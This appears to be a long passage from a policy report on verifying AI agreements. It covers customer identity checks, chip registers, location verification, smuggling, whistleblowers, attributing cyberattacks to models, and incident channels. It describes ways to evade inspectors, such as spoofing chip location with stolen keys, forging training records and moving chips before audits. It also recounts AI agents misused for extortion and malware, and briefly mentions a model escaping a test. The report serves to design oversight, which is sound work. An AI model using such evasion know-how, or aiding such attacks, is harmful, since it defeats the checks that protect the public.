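An ordinary account may require little more than an email address and a payment card. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document to use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under this rule, a network of 24,000 accounts would need thousands of real or forged documents. The strictest approach is restricted release, where the provider picks its customers individually, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

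Restricted release makes checking much easier, since inspectors could contact all 150 or so organisations that had access to Mythos by July. But each organisation has employees, contractors and suppliers, and intruders reached Mythos in April through a contractor's systems.

Even a perfect identity check would not stop someone using a stolen account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who stole access keys from companies they had hacked. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations with Claude's help. The provider's records would have shown a correctly identified, approved customer using the service it had paid for. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, though one distillation case involved a model of that class.

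Resellers are a larger gap, because a provider can know a reseller's name and address without knowing who is using the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but proxy services do, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The American agencies call such services "transfer stations" and say that some intermediaries automatically hide information about the user. The hosted-access clause would have to make authorised resellers identify their customers and pass on enough information to link suspicious accounts, but unauthorised resellers would ignore the clause.

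### What an inspector could audit

Inspectors can learn much without reading customers' conversations. The easiest test is to try to break the rules, such as by applying for accounts with false documents, paying through a suspected reseller, or using an approved account from a forbidden location. Inspectors could then sample customer files, with names and other private details hidden, to confirm that the provider did the required checks on each. For suspicious accounts, they could measure how long after each alarm the provider closed the account.

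Inspectors could also run mock distillation campaigns of different sizes and record how many exchanges they obtained before the provider stopped them. A campaign of 100,000 exchanges would need about 200 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 at the price assumed above. If the provider stopped all of 60 campaigns, inspectors could infer a miss rate below 5%, as with the staged thefts described earlier, but only for distillers about as skilled as the inspectors.

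A provider could still conceal a favoured customer by leaving it out of the records. Nuclear accounting suggests a partial check, because a data centre's output should balance:

tokens produced = tokens sent to listed customers + tokens used by the company itself

Inspectors could estimate the left side from the number of chips and how long they ran, or measure it with taps on the network cables. If their figure were off by 1%, a provider handling six billion tokens a minute could hide 60 million a minute, enough to supply all of Alibaba's alleged three-month campaign in three and a half days. The balance could therefore rule out only a very large secret customer.

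On the scale used here, the claim that a provider runs its stated identity checks and responds to alarms is *checkable* if inspectors can test the controls. The claim that no unauthorised actor uses the model or distils it on a large scale is *limited*. How far it can be verified depends on the size of the mock campaigns, the completeness of the records and the share of traffic that goes through resellers.

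The claim that nobody has distilled the model has to be taken on trust. The *s1* experiment used only 1,000 examples. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 10 million tokens, which one customer could buy for $250 and collect in a day. If a private group never published its student model, examiners would have nothing to test.

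## Tracking the chips needed to train and run models

A private group can train a frontier model without permission, or run a copy that someone else published or stole. Both take AI chips, which are expensive, come from a few factories and can't be copied like a file, so inspectors can count them much as the IAEA counts containers of plutonium. Counting them works far better against training than against running a finished model, because training takes many more chips.

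### How many chips a breach needs

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice), a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate described earlier, then two years from now a run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations would be enough to produce the same ability. Over 90 days, that run takes about 900 chips.

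Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A one-terabyte model fits in one server of eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, leaving about 500 gigabytes for the text it is processing. In the table, each chip is assumed to cost $40,000 and draw 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

| Activity | Chips | Cost of chips | Power | Share of a 100,000-chip data centre |
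|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | $1.3 billion | 48 MW | 32% |
| Training with 2.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days | 900 | $36 million | 1.4 MW | 0.9% |
| Running one copy | 8 | $320,000 | 12 kW | 0.008% |

One server can do a lot of harm. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second could keep 40 hacking agents working around the clock at 50 tokens a second each. A public service handling the six billion tokens a minute that OpenAI reported in October 2025 would need 50,000 such servers, or 400,000 chips. Inspectors who can find a large training run should therefore also be able to find a stolen model being used on that scale, but they might miss a gang's private copy, which would need thousands of times fewer chips. A patient gang may not even need AI chips, since an ordinary server with enough memory can run many large models slowly.

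### From the factory to the server rack

An inspector would start where the chips are made. A register would list each chip's serial number, its buyer and the site where it is supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. Manufacturers already number their products, but no international register exists, and a new one would miss the many chips already sold until someone found and counted them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, because a state could leave a batch off the register.

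Each resale would then need an entry. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. But a buyer's name is little evidence of who controls the buyer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies have Chinese owners. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a chain of transactions found in Chinese financing documents. According to the documents, an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which now rents them to Moonshot AI. Moonshot disputes the documents.

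Inspectors can sometimes catch a false buyer by checking where the buyer could run the chips. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Grunewald points out that these servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

The next step is to visit the site and count the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the chips by visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

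Counting chips needs no new technology, and with a complete register it takes little work. An inspector would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, if 32,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, a sample of about 10 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance, the inspector would have to check about 350 chips if 900 were missing, and about 34,000 if only a single server of eight chips were missing.

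The Megaspeed audit also shows how a count can be inconclusive. The seller did the counting and didn't publish the full results, and the visits happened at different times, so outsiders can't rule out that somebody moved chips between visits. An independent team would want to see all the chosen chips on the same day. It should also have each chip sign a message with its built-in key, because anyone can print a false label.

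### Working out location from signal delay

Inspectors can't visit every site every week, so several research groups have proposed checking locations remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A delay sets a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light:

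maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip registered in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, and gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. Even if the chip replied instantly, the signal can't have travelled more than 400 kilometres each way. The chip therefore can't be in China, because the nearest part, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

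A reply after 25 milliseconds would prove much less, because the chip could be on Hainan, or in Johor on a congested network. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer without cheating on the signature. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes the method as hard to fake for this reason.

Location verification looks fairly close to usable. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to update its chips' built-in software, and that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making such checks compulsory, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles, usually enough to tell one country from another.

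To verify a promise about private groups, inspectors would need to detect whether a group had moved chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse across town. They could put a timing server inside each declared site. A chip's reply within 10 microseconds would place it within a kilometre of the server, but only if the inspectors knew the chip's processing time to within a few microseconds.

Key theft is a more serious weakness. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer the messages while the chip is used elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. The method recognised up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

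A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. If 2% of 136,000 legitimately held chips were offline for repairs on a given day, 2,720 would fail to respond, and another 900 that had been stolen would not stand out at first. CSET therefore treats remote checks as a source of leads for physical inspectors. It judges this combination the most feasible option but says its shortcomings have received too little attention.

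### What the chips are doing

A chip that is registered and in its declared location may still be training a forbidden model. During training, thousands of chips compute in step and then exchange updates, so a site's power use tends to rise and fall regularly. Chips running models for customers work in small groups, and demand varies with the time of day. An inspector could try to classify workloads by these patterns without seeing any code or data.

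Scher and Thiergart expect telling workloads apart to be difficult if a state deliberately disguises its work, though perhaps feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code to learn what each undisguised workload looks like. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model spends much of that training stage generating answers, as it does for customers.

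They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data freely but send very little outside the group. At the rate assumed above, 128 chips produce 32,000 tokens a second, or roughly 130 kilobytes of text, so a limit of one megabyte a second would be more than enough to serve customers. But a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. Sending it through that connection would take 23 days, and ordinary training needs many thousands of updates. Inspectors could impose the limit with small changes to existing equipment, but they would have to keep monitoring the cables.

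Finally, inspectors can check the operator's account of its work by repeating some of it. A developer saves the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the save at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data and see whether the result is close to the save at its end. If 5% of a run's 1,000 intervals were false, checking 60 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one and would take about 6% of the computing used in the original run.

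This method, like replaying a model's answers, requires a machine that both sides trust. Researchers have also found ways to forge the records of a training run that never took place, and Baker and colleagues say that detecting such forgeries needs further tests. The method is reasonably well understood in theory, but no two governments have used it on each other.

Once inspectors have confirmed the declared work, they can subtract its chip-hours from the total available. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 68% of three months' chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, and more than 99.1% to rule out the 900-chip run.

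### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a larger scheme. Inspectors would have to establish four things: that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre went undeclared. The scheme has six layers, and any one of them could in principle be enough to establish all four.

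Three of the layers are technical:

- The chips themselves can record and sign what they run. This gives the fullest view, but the inspected state may have designed the chips.
- Cable taps, described earlier, can sample the traffic between chips. Operators could add these to existing machines, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.
- Power meters and other sensors can estimate how much work the chips did. They reveal little about its content, so inspectors would combine them with re-running.

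The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, which the next section covers.

A state would have to defeat every layer to cheat undetected. If it altered its chips to sign false records, a cable tap might show traffic that didn't match them. If it tampered with the taps, the power meters might show more work than it had declared. Suppose three layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a breach. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

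A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected, though. If the layers together had a 95% chance of detecting hidden work at a declared site but only a 40% chance of detecting a secret site, the state would build a secret site, and the scheme's chance of catching it would be 40%. The technical layers are also less independent of each other for secret sites. Inspectors would find these sites by tracking chips from the factory or by relying on chips that won't run without approval. Both methods require inspectors to know about every factory and find the older chips, so one false production record could defeat all three layers.

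The scheme is meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A 900-chip training run is below that scale, and a single server is far below it. Baker and colleagues think that signed chip records and cable taps might also cover small deployments of frontier models, since they could show where every copy of the weights went. Power meters could not cover small deployments, because a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000 from a meter accurate to 1%.

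### How soon the methods could work

Published estimates of when these methods will be ready differ less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They thought most other methods needed years of research, but that engineers could design and test a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips in less than two years. Two years have now passed, and no commercial data centre seems to use one.

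In July 2025, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they had identified, but warned that without substantial progress, states could probably get around the technical layers. They worry most about security built into chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's products of this kind, and if a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

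The Oxford report's five-year estimate allows for training spread over many small sites, which makes every verification method harder to apply. All three reports are consistent with a protocol that starts with registers and visits and later adds cable taps and trusted machines. The early version would require governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which neither the US nor China has offered to do.

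### What smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls are the largest test so far of whether anyone can keep chips away from particular users, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low figure would be enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

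Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had been detected, with a median of 25%. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which roughly agree, but both depend heavily on guesses about what reporters and police missed.

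Trade records provide a partial check on where chips go. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The figures include ordinary servers, and countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Still, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI machines. They say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips.

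*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the chips through university purchases and others through neighbouring countries, using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first such acknowledgement. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. His testimony settles that smuggling happens, but doesn't improve the estimates of its scale.

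Most of the smuggled chips probably went to companies that Beijing would authorise, so this smuggling would not breach a promise like Bessent's. It also happened without location checks and without China's help in stopping it, since selling these chips is legal there. A protocol that both governments wanted to enforce should track chips better. But it would start with hundreds of thousands of chips whose location no American regulator knows, and Beijing would have to admit to having them before it could register them.

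### The American bill on chip location

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it is one of three chip bills that lawmakers may include in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking but never put this in writing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China.

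The Chip Security Act is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and would let it choose among several, including "periodic" site audits. Rehman argues that these audits should be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

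The bill has a larger gap when the promise concerns non-state actors. It covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so Washington would not learn from it about a private group keeping chips in Ohio. Beijing would get no information from it at all. A protocol would need to apply the same checks to domestic chips and produce results that both sides could trust.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

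A group can train a model on rented chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 900 chips for 90 days would cost about $3.9 million. The cloud company would know how many chips the customer was using and for how long, and could be required to check who the customer is and who owns it before renting out more than a set number.

The United States now has a rule of this type, but it is aimed at a different group of customers. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies getting round export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate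 parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Under the assumptions above, 760 chips could do 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a little less than the smaller training run in the table, so the limit is low enough to be useful. The rule also adds up the processing performance of linked data centres that share work, but a customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers might still stay below the limit.

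The test depends on nationality, so the rule would cover Alibaba but not a criminal group with a company in Dubai. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The draft treaty would require cloud companies to check large customers, wherever they were based, against the list of authorised developers and report them to a common register, so that nobody could split an order between providers unnoticed.

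These checks don't work at the scale of a single server. Renting eight chips would cost less than $400 a day at the same price, and thousands of ordinary businesses do it. Most customers also expect the cloud company not to look at what they run.

The November rule also formally repealed most of the Biden administration's unenforced export rule, including its control on model weights.

### Training spread over many small sites

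A group could try to avoid attention by splitting a training run across many sites. Normally, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. If compression shrank the two-terabyte update by more than a hundredfold, it could be sent over a one-megabyte-per-second connection in under six hours. That would be fast enough if the sites exchanged updates once a day, so the bandwidth limit would have to be tighter to prevent this.

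Public projects of this kind are still small. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect used machines in several countries to make INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest model yet trained from scratch by participants scattered across the internet, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which some 150 chips could do in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 200 times larger, but the 900-chip run would be only six times larger.

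Spreading a training run across several sites makes the buildings harder to find but doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. A run of 10^26 operations could use seven sites of 5,000 chips each, but somebody would still have to buy or rent all 35,000. Scher and Thiergart call distributed training a core difficulty because it could force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres. The smaller run would be harder to detect, since it could use 113 sites with one eight-chip server each, and each site would look like a small business. Inspectors would have to discover from purchase records or network traffic that one group controlled them all.

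### Chips outside the register

A register based on Nvidia's sales would miss chips from other suppliers, especially Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Even one twenty-fifth of the number of chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 would be about 160,000. The US government can't make Huawei add location checks, so a protocol would work only if the Chinese government registered Huawei's output and let inspectors compare it with what the factories could make.

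Satellites can help find large undeclared sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) used images and public documents to estimate that the AI machines at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could draw up to 286 megawatts, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. A 48-megawatt site would be harder to spot but would still need a substantial electricity supply and cooling equipment. A 1.4-megawatt cluster could fit in an ordinary warehouse, and a single server could fit in a cupboard.

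Unlike states, private groups can't falsify a factory's production records or order a power company to keep quiet, so a government that wants to keep its promise has a good chance of catching a large unauthorised project on its own territory. A foreign inspector's confidence depends on whether that government is being honest.

The claim that no unauthorised group has done a large training run is *limited*, given a complete chip register, surprise visits and checks on cloud customers. Tens of thousands of chips would be very hard to hide for three months, but 900 might go unnoticed unless inspectors could account for more than 99% of a big data centre's work. The same checks could show that nobody is offering a stolen model to millions of users. The claim that no private group is running a single copy has to be *trusted*, because one copy can run on eight chips, which are too few for any of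 these methods to find reliably.

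## Finding breaches from outside

Inspectors can't find a stolen model by counting chips if it runs on only one server. It would more likely be discovered because a spy agency read the thieves' messages, an employee talked, somebody offered the model for sale, or an attack left traces of it. Spies and defectors exposed Khan's nuclear network and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Such discoveries depend heavily on luck, so a year without one is little evidence that no model has leaked.

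### Spies, defectors and sellers

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants without the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than on its own. They would leave spying to individual states, because an international body with its own spies would create new risks for its members. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

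If an intelligence agency intercepts a message in which a gang discusses its copy of a frontier model, the message shows that the gang believes it has one, but somebody may have sold the gang a fake. The agency also often can't publish the message without exposing its source, so other governments have to take the agency's word.

Defectors can be wrong or dishonest. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He relied largely on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. A defector's claim would be easier to check if he brought a copy of the weights, because a provenance test could show which model they came from. The test could not show whether the state had given the file to anyone else, or whether the defector had stolen it himself.

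Offers for sale are also fairly easy to test, and many sellers have less than they claim. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks found that two services criminals were selling as WormGPT ran on existing models, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. An investigator can send an unusual phrase through such a service and ask the suspected model's owner to search its logs for that phrase. If it appears, the seller is reselling hosted access. If it doesn't, but the service's answers closely match the model's, the seller may have a copy.

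To test whether the seller has the weights themselves, the investigator could pick 20 random positions in the file and ask the seller for the numbers stored there. The owner would compare the reply with the original. Even if the seller had a one-in-ten chance of guessing each number, the chance of guessing all 20 would be one in 10^20. A correct reply shows that the seller has access to a copy, but not how the copy got out. A seller with a copy could still give a wrong reply if the thief had compressed or reordered the file.

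### What insiders could report

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, so governments could set them up quickly. Baker and colleagues argue for them on the grounds that many people could witness a breach. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Data-centre staff, suppliers and the lawyers and accountants who handle purchases might also notice a breach.

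Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what their employer has declared. Under the scheme, they could confidentially read some of the company's claims and compare them with what they see at work. They would also regularly meet inspectors in person, which is the main defence against a state that tries to silence them. A government can block a website or tap a phone, but inspectors would notice if an employee stopped coming to scheduled meetings. If everybody has to attend, going to a meeting doesn't mark anyone as an informer.

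The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards, though rewards might attract false reports. Reports would be private and limited to agreed subjects, to keep whistleblowers from passing a company's training methods to its rivals.

Interviews could reveal a breach that nobody wants to report. Inspectors would question employees within the same agreed limits and look for inconsistencies. Honest people also misremember, so an inconsistency would justify more questions but not an accusation. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because they could be abused.

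These methods work much better for large breaches than for small ones. Suppose everyone who knows about a breach has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 94% if 287 people know, but only 5% if five know. Secretly training a frontier model takes a large team, while copying its weights for a favoured company might take two people. A state could also choose those two for their loyalty and keep them under surveillance.

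Automation will probably reduce the number of witnesses further. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but they would then be potential whistleblowers themselves.

Human whistleblowers would need legal protection in both the United States and China. An American who passes trade secrets to Chinese inspectors could face economic espionage charges. China broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of data related to national security. A protocol would have to exempt reports to inspectors from both countries' espionage laws.

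### The dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders can get into trouble even when they talk to an evaluator their employer works with. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

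The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher could have a good safety reason for telling METR something and still break a confidentiality rule. A protocol could reduce this ambiguity by listing in advance what employees may tell inspectors and having someone other than the employer decide whether a disclosure went too far.

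The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, other employees are less likely to report problems, whichever account of the dismissals is correct. The three could argue their case in public, which an employee in China might find much harder.

### Tracing an attack to a model

After a cyberattack, investigators can identify the model most reliably if the attackers used it on its owner's servers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped the criminal break into networks, choose which data to steal and write ransom notes, some for more than $500,000.

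Anthropic could describe the operation in detail because it had records of the sessions. It banned the accounts and shared technical indicators with other organisations. Session records are strong evidence of which model the attacker used but weaker evidence of who the attacker was, since criminals use false names and stolen accounts. Outsiders also have to trust the company's choice of what to publish.

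If attackers run an open-weight or stolen model on their own machines, no provider has records, so investigators depend on what they can recover from the attack. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, described malware called LameHug, which sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder model through Hugging Face and ran the commands it got back. The model's name appeared in the malware's code. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

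Investigators can identify a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, apparently the first AI-powered ransomware. The code contained instructions for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. ESET had identified the model correctly, but PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and there had been no criminal attack.

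If investigators recover both a prompt and the answer, they can test how well different models explain the answer:

evidence for A over B = log *P*(answer | prompt, A) − log *P*(answer | prompt, B)

If model A gives each token, on average, a 10% higher probability than model B does, a 500-token answer is 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20, times as likely to have come from A as from B. However, an untested third model, perhaps a fine-tuned version of A, might fit even better. An attacker could also plant text from a rival's model. The most worrying result would be a strong match with a closed model whose owner had no record of the exchange, because that would suggest a copy outside the owner's servers.

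Often investigators recover only commands and code. Very fast, tireless activity suggests that an AI system was involved, but it doesn't identify the model.

### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. Large amounts of food spoiled, and at least 15 fires broke out. On 9 November, the French government blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026).

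The French report gives four grounds for blaming the unit:

- The attackers had used the same servers to probe industrial equipment from Schneider Electric, with techniques the unit had used since at least April.
- They found targets with FOFA, a scanning tool the unit habitually uses.
- A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

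Another group of hackers could have imitated any one of these, but imitating all four would be harder. The report doesn't mention an AI model.

*France Blames Iran for a Cyberattack That Heated Supermarket Refrigerators* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that France summoned Iran's ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that Iran's foreign minister denied the accusation. A second wave of attacks hit several other European countries on 1 and 2 November. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026) also covers claims by NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking group. There was therefore some dispute about who the attackers were before anyone brought up the tools they used.

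On 12 November Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the French attack was a case of "the Iranians using a Chinese model". International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the remark and describes the claim as not yet independently substantiated. Bessent put the number of shops at 150. In the published quotations, he did not name the model or say how he knew about it.

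China responded mainly through state media. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quoted Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, who questioned the basis of the claim and called for objective evidence and technical analysis. On 27 November, Hu Dingkun wrote in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily that the claim was a baseless smear and that none of the official French, American, German or Swedish documents mentioned a Chinese model. The article also cited a British official who said the attackers had exploited known flaws in old equipment and had not needed advanced AI.

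The British official's point is stronger. Investigators may not have looked for a model, or may have kept what they found secret, so its absence from their documents proves little. But CERT-FR reports that the Iranian unit already had scripts for finding and controlling several other brands of industrial equipment by June 2024. Hackers with that experience could probably have attacked poorly protected refrigerators without a frontier model, though they might have used one to save time.

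Bessent had also said that Chinese models lack guardrails. Hu Dingkun replied that Moonshot and Tencent had removed data on offensive hacking when training their latest models. Those models came out on 24 October and 4 November, after the first French attack, so his reply doesn't help establish what the attackers used.

Bessent may have had secret intelligence, so his claim is unproven rather than false, much like his July claim about watermarks. Even if it is true, it doesn't show a breach of the promise he announced in May, because the Revolutionary Guard is part of the Iranian state. If the model was open-weight, anyone could have had it, and the question would be whether its developer had published a model above the threshold.

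### A channel for reporting incidents

Washington could have raised its suspicion with Beijing privately. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents that might suit that purpose, but they have published little about how it will work. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page summit statement as light on details.

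A few days before the summit, Bessent said the United States was proposing a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he didn't explain how it would work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts early in a crisis. He thought such a channel could work without strategic trust, because both countries are vulnerable.

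The public statements don't specify whether a stolen model counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one, or whether the other side has to reply. A model that escapes from a test, a theft of weights and a criminal attack using a hosted model would each require different information. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They also cite Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who doubts that the channel will be used effectively. They point out that the channel has no role for private companies, which is a serious gap because companies hold the weights and would normally be the first to know of a theft.

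A government that has lost a model has reasons to keep quiet. Let *r* be the cost of admitting the loss, *q* the chance that the other side finds out anyway, and *d* the cost of being caught concealing it. Self-interest favours reporting only if

*r* < *qd*

If the chance of discovery, *q*, is 10%, the consequences of being caught have to be more than ten times as bad as those of admitting the loss for admission to be the better choice. In April 1986 the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. A leaked model gives off nothing that a neighbouring country can measure, so *q* is much lower than for a nuclear accident.

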